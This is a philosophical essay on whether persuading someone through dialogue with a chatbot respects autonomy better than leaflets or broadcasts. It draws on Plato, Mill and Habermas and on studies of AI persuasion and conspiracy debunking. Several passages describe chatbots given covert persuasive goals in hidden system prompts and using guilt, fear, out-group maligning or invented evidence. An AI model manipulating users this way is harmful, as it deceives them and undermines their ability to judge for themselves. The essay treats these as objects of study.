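# Whether dialogue with an AI respects autonomy better than one-way messaging

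## What it means to respect autonomy while changing a mind

A one-way message, such as a leaflet or a broadcast, tries to change the beliefs of people who cannot question it. In a dialogue, each side responds to what the other has just said. For most of history dialogue needed a person on each side, so anyone who wanted to reach a large public had to print or broadcast. Chatbots removed that limit. They can converse with millions of people at once, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney noted in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Many philosophers think dialogue is more respectful because it treats people as reasoners. Critics reply that a chatbot can tailor every answer to a user who has no way of seeing what purpose the answers serve. Judging between these views requires knowing what it means to respect autonomy.

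Suppose a woman believes that NASA filmed the moon landings in a studio, because the flag in the photographs seems to ripple although the moon has no air, and because the black sky has no stars. She might read in a museum leaflet that a horizontal rod along the top held the flag out, and that a camera set for a brightly lit surface uses too short an exposure to capture stars. She might hear the same two points from a friend. Or she might type her doubts into a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to change her mind, and get the same two points in reply. The arguments are equally good in all three cases. But she can't ask the leaflet questions, she knows her friend and roughly what her friend wants, and she knows next to nothing about the operator.

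Autonomy here means governing one's own beliefs and choices by reasons one can examine and accept as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes much the same idea and contrasts it with living under manipulative or distorting outside forces. Philosophers usually require both competence, which includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception, and authenticity, which often means that a person can reflect on what moves her and endorse it. Much of this literature concerns desires and values, but the two requirements apply fairly easily to beliefs. For example, a person governs her own view of the moon landings to the extent that she can weigh the evidence and would, on reflection, stand by how she weighed it.

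People arguing about persuasion tend to shift between different meanings of "autonomy." The philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four: a capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. The important distinction here is between having the capacity to reason, using it on a given occasion, and being treated by others as someone who has it.

The woman may have the full capacity for autonomy but never have used it on the moon landings, having picked the idea up from a video without examining it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes the condition of autonomy as the effective exercise of that capacity, and by that measure she falls short on this one topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, this mostly doesn't entitle others to steer her. As long as an adult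 keeps the basic ability to consider her options, overriding her will for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, even if outside pressures already limit her independence. Intervention might still be justified in the end, according to the entry, but it would fall short of the full respect people owe each other.

Whether a person exercises her autonomy is separate from whether others treat her as autonomous. A conversation with the chatbot might lead her to examine the evidence carefully for the first time, even though its operator thinks of her as a malfunction to be repaired. The museum's staff might write their leaflet for an intelligent adult, who throws it away unread. Evidence that the chatbot got her thinking is therefore not evidence that the operator respected her, or vice versa.

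### Rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion is influence that offers reasons and evidence for the other person to judge. For chatbots, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it as output likely to convince people by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Coercion changes a person's options by attaching a threat or an irresistible incentive to one of them. Manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" without changing the options (Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). As a working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses, subverts or exploits someone's judgement, though philosophers disagree about whether it must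 also be hidden.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that defining manipulation as whatever falls between rational persuasion and coercion includes too much. Dressing up for a job interview is neither an argument nor a threat, yet it doesn't seem manipulative. Real attempts at influence also mix these categories. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who makes a sound scientific case for exercise while shaming the client's body.

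Manipulation is much harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it, by the philosopher Robert Noggle, finds problems with every major definition. Many theorists hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, this definition excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, since someone being guilt-tripped can still think. But if any non-rational influence counts, the definition includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which are not obviously manipulative even when they give the smoker no new information.

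Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to get the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or misplaced attention, as Iago does to Othello. Nagging is hard to explain on this view. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times a day hides nothing and need not induce any false belief, yet a parent who gives in could fairly complain of manipulation.

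Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, because the nagger makes refusal tiresome. But that view doesn't count pure misdirection as manipulation, since misdirection puts no burden on the person who resists. Most defenders of the pressure view therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

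Klenk looks for the common factor in how the influencer chose the method. On this account, influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the choice of method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. The manipulator does not care whether the method reveals reasons. Suppose the chatbot's operator tried a hundred phrasings on earlier users and kept the one that persuaded the most people, which happened to be an accurate, calm explanation of the missing stars. The explanation does not bypass reason, trick anyone or pressure anyone. Klenk's account would still count it as manipulative, because the operator chose it only for its effectiveness. That seems a harsh judgment of the explanation, though perhaps not of the operator, who would have used a lie just as readily if it had scored higher.

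Manipulation doesn't need a conversation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election. In it, a small child counted flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Writers on the subject often cite the advertisement as a paradigm of manipulation, though its television audience had no chance to reply.

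The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that a manipulator typically relies on the target to make her own choice, and so doesn't take it away. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, is that a person with false information is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some sort. This reply seems even stronger for beliefs, because tampering with the evidence a person reasons from interferes with the beliefs she is supposed to govern, even if she draws every inference herself.

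### What shapes a chatbot's replies

Accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's intentions are hard to apply to chatbots, because philosophers dispute whether chatbots have intentions. How chatbots produce their replies is better understood. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing, and in the process, as Tarsney describes, the model can pick up facts and learn to simulate some human reasoning. They then usually adjust it with human feedback to make it a helpful conversation partner that produces fewer objectionable replies. Finally, the organisation that deploys the chatbot can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. In the moon-landing case, the system prompt might instruct the model to find out why the user doubts the landings and to persuade her that they happened. Each reply depends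 on the training, those instructions and what she has typed so far.

If an AI's replies turn out to be manipulative, who or what has manipulated the user? One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does and so software never manipulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry predicts that many readers will dislike both answers, and lists others. One, following Klenk, is to ask whether the system influences people in a way that shows any concern for their reasons. Another is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. These two are the most useful for comparing dialogue with one-way messaging, because they apply equally well to a printed leaflet and the people who commissioned it.

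### Four tests

Since no account of manipulation commands agreement, a comparison of formats does better with several questions than with one definition. Applied to the woman and whoever is trying to persuade her, they are:

1. Does the influence work through reasons she can assess?
2. Can she object and get an answer?
3. Would she endorse the change if she knew the persuader's aims and methods?
4. Did she invite the attempt, and can she leave?

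The question about reasons comes from the definition of rational persuasion. It shouldn't require her to verify everything herself. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony at face value once they judge the source credible, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. She only needs something to judge, either the explanation of the missing stars or the museum's record of getting things right. True statements can still fail this test. Tarsney's example is a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group to suggest, without ever asserting, that the group's crime rate is unusually high.

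A leaflet fails the test of objection because it cannot respond to its reader. The woman can argue with it in her head or look things up elsewhere, but if her real worry is radiation on the journey and the leaflet covers only the flag and the stars, her worry goes unanswered. The museum does nothing wrong by printing an honest leaflet, but she misses a benefit that the format cannot supply. A dialogue could answer her, but it also carries a risk. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that reciprocal exchange allows an AI system's manipulation strategies to shift with the user's input in real time, so when she raises the radiation worry, she also reveals where she is open to pressure.

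The endorsement test adapts Tarsney's proposal for AI systems. Under that proposal, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and adequate time to deliberate. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. A test of whether the resulting belief is true or fits the evidence would instead let a system conceal data on vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Deciding when such concealment is benign would in effect build the developers' or regulators' own beliefs and values into the system.

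The test is stricter if she must also know the persuader's aims and methods. Suppose the chatbot cites a laboratory report that doesn't exist, and she comes to accept that the moon landings happened. If she were fully informed, she would still believe in the landings but would object to how she was persuaded, so the change fails the test even though her new belief is true.

Any test of this kind faces an objection that critics raise against endorsement theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy. Manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as thoroughly as the attitudes she is reflecting on, so a persuader skilled enough to change her mind may also be skilled enough to make her approve of the change. Tarsney's conditions help somewhat, because they are meant to be ones in which researchers could place a person, or nearly so. They could show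 her the system prompt and the evidence the chatbot left out, give her time, and ask again. The conversation would still have influenced her answer, but that answer would be better evidence than a satisfaction score collected at the end of the chat.

Respect for autonomy also depends on whether people invited the persuasion and how easily they can leave it. People often want to be persuaded, and El-Sayed and colleagues give weight management and educational coaching as examples. Designers use the term "roach motel" for a service that is easy to join and exhausting to cancel. Klenk counts its customers as victims of manipulation even though they can see what is going on. An unrequested leaflet does badly on invitation but very well on exit, since the reader can put it down in a second. A friend talking over dinner is harder to get away from. A chatbot may do well on both counts if the user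 opened the conversation knowing its purpose, and badly if she came to ask about something else. Pressing good arguments on someone who has asked for them to stop can also fail to respect autonomy, even without manipulation.

The four tests can't be combined into a single score, and some matter more than others. Failing the first through deceit is wrong, whereas someone can often fail the second without doing anything wrong.

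### Why success settles nothing

None of the tests depends on whether she changed her mind. Manipulation does not seem to work conspicuously better or worse than argument, so the persuasion rate is a poor guide to respect. The best direct evidence for this comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a chatbot for at least five exchanges. Its system prompt gave it a covert goal and, for roughly half of these participants, also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. For the rest, the prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A comparison group turned over static cards whose arguments leaned to one side.

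The researchers then had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. These cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it didn't. On policy questions, both versions of the chatbot moved people more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so someone who knew only how many people had changed their minds could not have told which prompt the chatbot was using. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were associated with more, although these are correlations and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Results on other topics were less consistent. In finance, the openly manipulative prompt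 was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards.

Failing to persuade the woman doesn't show that the operator respected her autonomy either. If a dishonest chatbot leaves her unconvinced, the operator has still tried to manipulate her. An honest persuader can also leave someone with a mistaken belief when both lack a relevant fact. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, good reasons persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

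The DeepMind studies also show how easily differences other than format can affect a comparison between formats. Participants who read cards on health believed they were reading reviews from focus groups, while those who read cards on policy believed they were reading opinions summarised from internet searches. The health cards worked unusually well, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the focus-group framing may partly explain why the chatbot looked weaker on that topic. The conversations could also cover matters that the cards left out. A gap between chatbot and cards in such a design therefore reflects the arguments and their apparent source as well as the format.

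The ethical argument can go wrong in the same way. Dialogue looks more respectful than one-way messaging if we compare a patient, truthful chatbot with a tobacco company's advert, and less respectful if we compare a scam chatbot with a public health leaflet. A fair comparison keeps the content and the sponsor the same, so the museum that prints the leaflet should also run the chatbot, with the same facts and the same wish to correct the woman's belief. Her friend does not belong in this comparison, because a friend brings years of trust that neither format has, but the example is still a good reminder of what people value in being able to answer back.

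Experiments can partly isolate the effect of dialogue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared AI conversation with a static message that was also AI-generated, so that human versus machine authorship couldn't explain the result, and found the conversation significantly more persuasive. The content may still have differed, because several turns have room for far more argument than a single message.

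## The Socratic and deliberative case for exchange over speeches and texts

The classic philosophical arguments for conversation, from Plato onward, concern how people are persuaded rather than how many. Plato, writing in Athens in the fourth century BC, thought speeches persuaded people far too well. In a good conversation, the speaker answers the listener's objections, offers reasons that suit her, gets her agreement along the way, and is willing to change their own mind. A chatbot might do some of these things without the others.

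### Answering objections

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth presents his invention, writing, to Thamus, the king of Egypt, and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop exercising their memories, and that because they will read many things without a teacher, they will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant.

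Socrates then adds that written words are like painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A reader who wants to know more gets the same words again. A text also reaches both people who understand it and people who have no business with it, and its author has to defend it when someone attacks it unfairly. Socrates prefers the living speech of a person who knows the subject. Such a person picks a suitable listener, as a farmer picks suitable soil, and leaves her with ideas she can defend and pass on.

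That last condition is a demanding measure of success. By Plato's standard, the woman who doubted the moon landings should be able to explain the missing stars to a friend who raises an objection she hasn't heard before, not just say in a survey that she now believes the landings happened.

John Stuart Mill's *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), gives a different reason for wanting objections answered. Mill thought that even a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it, because the believer forgets the grounds for it and eventually much of its meaning. He made an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side. Elsewhere a person has to weigh conflicting reasons. On morals, religion and politics, Mill estimated that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems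 to favour its rivals. He concluded that someone who can't answer the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring her own opinion.

Mill also thought that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them as well as they can. He did not think it enough to hear them from one's own teachers, who state them in their own way and attach refutations. A leaflet that lists "common myths" about the moon landings, each followed by a correction, presents opposing arguments in the way he warned against.

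At least on the surface, a chatbot removes the defect that Plato found in writing, because it can respond to the woman's worry about radiation. Socrates remarks that written words seem to speak with intelligence until someone questions them and gets no answer. But a reader can tell from this silence that she has reached the end of what the author provided. A chatbot rarely runs out of words, and a fluent reply may be false or beside the point, so the woman loses one of her warning signs.

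Whether a chatbot can meet Mill's demand depends on why he wanted real believers. He said they put the case in its most persuasive form. If that is his only reason, an opponent that believes nothing would do as long as it argued equally well. Mill did accept an imaginary devil's advocate where no real opponents exist, and he wished that teachers would find "some contrivance" to press the difficulties of a question on a learner as forcefully as an opponent eager to convert him. A chatbot instructed to argue for the other side comes close to this. But people who hold a view know which considerations keep them attached to it, and those may not be the ones that appear most often in print. Believers could read a chatbot's version of their case and judge whether it includes those considerations.

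A debunking dialogue, in which a chatbot is instructed to argue someone out of a conspiracy belief, meets only half of Mill's standard. The woman hears the case for the landings from an able advocate, but only she argues the case against them, and she has far less information to hand than the chatbot. This imbalance matters little here because the case against is so weak, but it matters a lot on a disputed question of policy. There, she would do better by Mill's standard to read two opposing pamphlets than to have one long conversation with a single side, because his argument is for opposition, which print can supply as well as talk.

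Plato also wanted speakers to fit their reasons to the listener. In the *Phaedrus*, a competent speaker knows the truth about the subject, understands the different kinds of soul, and gives elaborate speeches to complex souls and simple ones to simple souls. A leaflet writer has to guess what a typical reader doubts, whereas a chatbot can ask. Yet Plato describes this skill as useful for persuasion as well as instruction, so sophists can use it as well as teachers. Talking to one person at a time doesn't protect the listener either. Socrates suggests that rhetoric, the art of enchanting the mind with arguments, is practiced in private houses as well as in courts and assemblies.

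### Winning the hearer's own agreement

Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925) is about the difference between teaching and mere persuasion. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, concedes to Socrates that an orator gives a court or assembly belief without knowledge, because there isn't time to teach so many people about such important matters. The orator can therefore be more persuasive than a doctor in front of a crowd, but only because the crowd knows no medicine.

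Polus, a follower of Gorgias, then argues that a wrongdoer can be happy if he escapes punishment, and is confident that everyone agrees. Socrates replies that appealing to general agreement is how people win in the law courts, where one side produces more reputable witnesses than the other, and that false witnesses can crush a man who is right. He wants only one witness, Polus himself, and Plato has him say of everyone else, "the many I dismiss." He thinks he will have achieved nothing unless Polus agrees, and he holds Polus to the same standard.

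Reading this as a preference for conversations over speeches doesn't fit one of Gorgias's own examples. He boasts that he has often visited patients who refused medicine or surgery and talked them into it after the doctor had failed. He did this at the bedside, one patient at a time, and presumably did them good. But the patients still didn't understand why they needed the treatment. A chatbot could likewise leave the woman with a true belief but no better grasp of photography than before.

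Plato's fullest example of the alternative is a geometry lesson in the *Meno* (trans. Lamb, 1924). Meno has complained that Socrates numbs people like an electric ray, leaving them unable to say what they confidently said before. Socrates offers a demonstration, and Meno calls over a boy enslaved in his household who has never learned geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet, then asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

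1. The boy says the side must be twice as long. Socrates draws the four-foot square, and the boy sees that it contains four of the original squares. Its area is sixteen, when he wanted eight.
2. The right length must therefore lie between two feet and four. The boy tries three and finds that three times three is nine.
3. He admits that he doesn't know. Socrates tells Meno that the boy is better off than before, because he used to think he knew and would have had no wish to find out.
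4. Socrates puts four of the two-foot squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. He asks how big it is, and the boy says he doesn't understand.
5. Socrates asks whether each diagonal cuts a small square in half. The boy agrees, then counts four of these halves in the tilted square and two in the original. The tilted square is therefore twice as big, with an area of eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

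The diagonal is 2√2 feet, or about 2.83. No fraction equals it exactly, so the boy could never have found it by guessing better numbers. Socrates had told him he could point to the line if he preferred not to calculate it.

Socrates and Meno agree that every opinion the boy gave was his own, which Socrates takes as evidence that the soul remembers things it knew before birth. Even if one rejects that theory, there is something to admire in the exchange, because the boy could see from the drawing, without being told, that his first two answers were wrong. Socrates says the boy's new opinions are still only like a dream, and that he would need the same questions many times and in many forms before he understood the matter as exactly as anyone.

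The obvious objection is that Socrates gave the boy the answer. Socrates drew the diagonals, and asking whether each one cuts its square in half more or less tells the boy what to say. Plato knew this objection. In his *Republic*, Adeimantus tells Socrates that people who answer his questions feel he leads them a little astray at each step, because they are less skilled at this game than he is. He says their small concessions add up until they are trapped like weak draughts players with no move left, though they still believe they were right.

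Leading questions do little harm in the geometry lesson, since the boy can check every step against the figure in front of him. Questions about the moon landings vary more. "Would a camera set for floodlit grass pick up faint stars?" is a leading question, but the woman can test it at a football ground with her phone. "Why would the Soviet Union have kept quiet, when it was tracking the spacecraft?" contains a historical claim, and if she tries to answer, she has accepted a premise she can't check from where she is sitting. The argument may be good, but answering the question doesn't make the premise her own discovery. Geometry is also the subject Mill exempted because there is nothing to say on the wrong side, so Plato's best demonstration comes from the subject where a skilled questioner can do the least harm.

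A person's agreement may also be insincere. Later in the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that anyone who tests another person's beliefs properly needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness. He complains that Gorgias and Polus were too embarrassed to say what they thought. He praises Callicles for having all three qualities, but Callicles eventually starts agreeing only to finish the argument and please Gorgias. A chatbot may reduce embarrassment, because the woman can admit a foolish-sounding doubt without anyone watching, but she can still type "OK, fair enough" just to end the conversation.

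None of this requires the chatbot to hold beliefs. The commitment that Socrates wanted from Polus has to come from the person answering, and software can ask for it by inviting the woman to explain the missing stars in her own words and then pointing out anything that doesn't follow. But someone who is being questioned may not be free to refuse. The boy in the *Meno* was summoned by his owner and could hardly have declined to answer.

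### Being open to the other side's reasons

Socrates tells Gorgias that he is as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else, and that being refuted benefits him more because it frees him from a false belief. He would be happy to drop the discussion if Gorgias doesn't feel the same way.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in 2026, built a social theory on a similar contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes communicative action as an attempt to reach agreement through claims that the other person can challenge. Someone who makes a statement implicitly claims that it is true, appropriate and sincere, and vouches that she could give good reasons for it. The hearer is free to accept or reject these claims. Strategic action is an attempt to influence other people to achieve one's own ends. Tufts University's introduction to Habermas describes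 it as making the other person your instrument, for example by threatening or paying them. Strategic action can be concealed, when a speaker talks normally and lets the hearer believe, mistakenly, that they are trying to reach an understanding.

Wanting to persuade someone doesn't by itself make an action strategic. Habermas later accepted that people can pursue further goals through conversation, provided they seek understanding "without reservation." The museum may hope to convince visitors that the landings happened, as long as it relies entirely on reasons they are free to reject and admits what it is doing. If it presents its chatbot as a neutral helper but instructs it in the system prompt to change a visitor's mind, that is concealed strategic action, even if every sentence the chatbot produces is true.

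Many critics of this theory deny that people who act strategically must be selfish or incapable of stable cooperation. Most commentators also think Habermas failed to prove one of his central claims, that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. Some of them still find the distinction between the two uses helpful, and a comparison of persuasive formats needs only that distinction.

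Deliberative democrats, who hold that laws are legitimate when citizens have reasoned about them together, turned openness into a political requirement. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that citizens owe one another reasons that could be accepted by people who disagree but also want fair terms of cooperation. Joshua Cohen's earlier *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) argued that participants should expect reasons rather than power to settle what happens to their proposals. Nobody can sincerely expect that while treating their own proposal as beyond discussion. Reciprocity here therefore means that both parties are open to being persuaded by the other's reasons.

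The political argument for reciprocity is strongest where one side must live under the other's decision. It has less force in the case of the moon landings, since the museum is not making a law. A weaker reason still applies there, which is that someone who asks another person to reconsider but would never do so themselves is claiming an authority over the facts that they ought to justify.

There are good grounds to doubt that a chatbot can be open in this way. It may concede a point, but the concession normally affects only its conversations with that user. The trained model doesn't change, the operator's instructions still apply, and the next user with the same objection has to start over. A chatbot that gives way whenever a user pushes hard enough isn't open to reasons either, because bad arguments would work as well as good ones. A chatbot also has nothing at stake, whereas a friend who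 turns out to be wrong has to live with it and might be more careful next time.

One could reply that the woman only needs the chatbot to respond to good arguments, whatever is going on inside it. Socrates had no real doubt about the diagonal, and it would be odd to say that he wronged the boy by knowing the answer. He could be confident and still open, as long as he would have changed his mind if the boy had found a real mistake in the proof. Researchers can test a chatbot for the same disposition by putting a false claim into its system prompt, giving it a sound objection, and seeing whether it backs down. If the operator has told it to hold its position whatever the user says, it will presumably fail.

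This second view seems right for questions of fact, though most of the openness has to come from the operator. The museum can read visitors' objections and correct its material when they have a point. It could do the same with letters about the leaflet, so a museum that answers its letters may be more open to visitors' reasons than one that runs a chatbot and never reads the logs. The doubts count for more when citizens are deciding how to live together, because a chatbot, however responsive, is not a fellow citizen who will have to obey the law under discussion.

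### A chatbot that asks instead of arguing

A chatbot need not have a conclusion to defend. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes AI systems that would help people think through questions, much as Socrates claimed to do, instead of steering them towards a chosen answer. He is mainly worried about "nudges," which change people's behaviour by altering how choices are presented without removing any options. He regards both AI nudging and social media recommender systems as automated rhetoric, and wants to automate philosophy instead.

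Koralus starts by observing that a question from outside can change a person's view without making the new view any less her own. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at a watch justifies a belief about the time. Koralus then asks about a person who looks at her watch at noon and believes it's noon because the watch shows noon, but the watch is broken. Does she know that it's noon? Most people say that she doesn't, and begin to doubt the definition. This change of mind is their own whether they thought of the question themselves or Socrates asked it.

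Koralus explains ownership through what he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it no matter which questions from an appropriate range she considered, even if she hasn't considered them all. People seek this equilibrium "weakly," meaning they respond to questions that come up without searching for new ones indefinitely. The range is also limited, so a physicist doesn't have to rule out an evil demon who falsifies every measurement.

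The woman's original belief may well be out of equilibrium in this sense. If someone asked her why photographs of floodlit football matches show no stars either, she might see for herself that a black sky proves nothing. On this account, an outside influence respects her autonomy if it helps her towards judgements she would still hold after such questions. This resembles asking whether she would endorse the change if fully informed, but it is easier to apply in a conversation, where the questions can be raised one at a time.

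Koralus thinks influence can be disrespectful even when it takes the form of a question. In one of his examples, a hurried customer on a food delivery app would normally order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would stand by that choice on reflection. A banner asks whether he has seen what's most popular today, and he orders something else for fear of missing out. The question moved him away from this equilibrium. Koralus writes that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher," and he distinguishes them by whether the questioner is trying to support the other person's search for the truth. He concludes that an AI system must itself seek the truth, because otherwise it would have no basis for helping others find it.

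Koralus's model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student meets the main views and questions in an area and doesn't hold her own view as a dogma. The tutor doesn't try to convert her, and neither has failed if they end up disagreeing. Koralus also wants users to control their own systems, with strong privacy and protection from interference by companies and governments. The museum's chatbot wouldn't meet this requirement, however gently it asked its questions, because the museum controls it.

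The proposal is attractive, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of questions. Koralus accepts that the tutor's opinion will guide which questions come up, and that a novice may not know what that opinion is. This is harmless if the tutor is trustworthy. If not, Adeimantus's complaint applies again, and the tutor's apparent neutrality makes the problem worse. A tutor, human or AI, should at least say what they think when the student asks.

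Another problem is who decides which range of questions is appropriate. Koralus would take the questions from communities of truth-seekers that the user wants to join. But the members of a moon-hoax forum also consider themselves truth-seekers, and they have well-developed questions about flags and shadows. A belief in the hoax might be quite stable under all of them. Koralus could answer that the members aren't really seeking the truth, which is probably correct, but then someone other than the user has to make that judgement.

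Koralus doesn't test such a system. He cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs, and takes it as an early sign that the goal isn't too ambitious. However, that chatbot had instructions to persuade, which his tutor would not have, so the result is only indirectly encouraging.

### What readers can do

Plato's case against writing has survived for more than two thousand years because he wrote it down. A reader sets her own pace, and nobody is waiting for her answer. She can stop at a sentence that bothers her, go back two pages, or compare the museum's leaflet with a printout from a hoax website. This helps with the problem that Adeimantus described. In a fast conversation she can lose track of small concessions, but on a page every step stays where it was, and she can look for the one that went wrong.

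Typed conversation with a chatbot keeps some of these advantages, because the woman can scroll up or take a day to reply. Spoken conversation with a chatbot loses most of them. Plato's choice between living speech and dead letters doesn't quite fit typed chat, which is both. Still, her transcript gives one side's case in the order her questions happened to raise it, and each new reply invites her to respond before she has reread the previous one.

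Another advantage of writing is that anyone may read it, a feature Socrates disliked. The same leaflet reaches the woman, a retired engineer and a journalist. If it gets the camera exposure wrong, the engineer can complain, and the museum can correct it for everybody. Koralus makes a similar point about personalised nudges. If one person sees a health warning and another doesn't, they have no shared experience from which to argue about the policy. A million private conversations also lack this shared experience, and an error in one may never reach anyone able to recognise it.

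Mill gives the best reply in defence of conversation. A person who learns only from teachers and books, he wrote, is "under no compulsion to hear both sides," and most people don't. The woman could look up the museum's evidence on radiation, but she could also stop reading as soon as the leaflet annoyed her. Conversation doesn't guarantee that she would make the effort to hear both sides either, and whether users argue back is an empirical question. But Mill thought an opinion counted as knowledge if its holder had done the mental work of a controversy, whether other people forced it on her or she did it alone, which he said took "much greater labour."

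Reading and exchange have often gone together. The public sphere that Habermas described began in the coffee houses and salons of early modern Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people met there to discuss novels and later applied the same critical skills to public affairs. They could disagree about a text they had all read. The museum could similarly publish its leaflet and offer a chatbot to answer questions about it. The woman would get a reply about radiation, and she, the engineer and the journalist could check the chatbot's answers against a fixed public statement.

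## What debunking chatbots achieved, and whether the dialogue was needed

The kind of experiment that encouraged Koralus began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for certainty or for feeling special, which implies that facts should make little difference to believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because a standard rebuttal can easily miss the evidence a particular believer has in mind. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who share a theory may hold it on quite different evidence.

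In the first of their two main experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it at least 50 then talked with the same model. A random 60% discussed their theory, and the other 40%, the control group, discussed a neutral topic. For the first group, the model received the participant's reasons and rating, and instructions to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Then everyone rated the sentence again.

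Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group. In relative terms, it fell by 21% among those who had the discussion and by 1% among the controls. The often-quoted fall of about 20% is therefore a fall in average confidence, such as from 80 to 64, not the share of believers who gave up their theory. After the discussion, 27% of participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. In a second experiment with slightly different questions, the discussion reduced belief by 12.3 points more than the control condition did.

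The two effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the ordinary spread of answers. Those are very large effects for eight minutes of reading and typing, but the way the researchers chose participants probably inflated them. Only people in the upper half of the scale could take part, so their starting answers lay close together, and dividing by a narrow spread makes any change look bigger. The change in points on the scale is therefore a safer measure of the effect.

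Participants in the first experiment rated the sentence again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not changed significantly since the end of the chat. Even if the 14% who skipped the follow-up had returned fully to their old view, a difference of 12.7 points would remain. Belief in a list of other conspiracy theories that the chat had not covered fell by about 3 points. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their outlook, belief in it fell less, by only about 6 points, and the margin of error extended almost to zero.

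Rand said that the result "wasn't like mind control" and that the chatbot was "essentially following facts," according to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024). The 2024 experiments couldn't establish that, because the control group had talked about something else. The two groups therefore differed in the evidence they read, in whether their reasons were answered, and in whether they were challenged at all. This kind of comparison shows that the combination works, but to learn which part works, researchers have to remove the parts one at a time.

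### The errors and the correction

The numbers above come from the original article, whose data contained mistakes. In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the editors look into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that problems in the public dataset had made some of the published values hard to reproduce. The authors found that their analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

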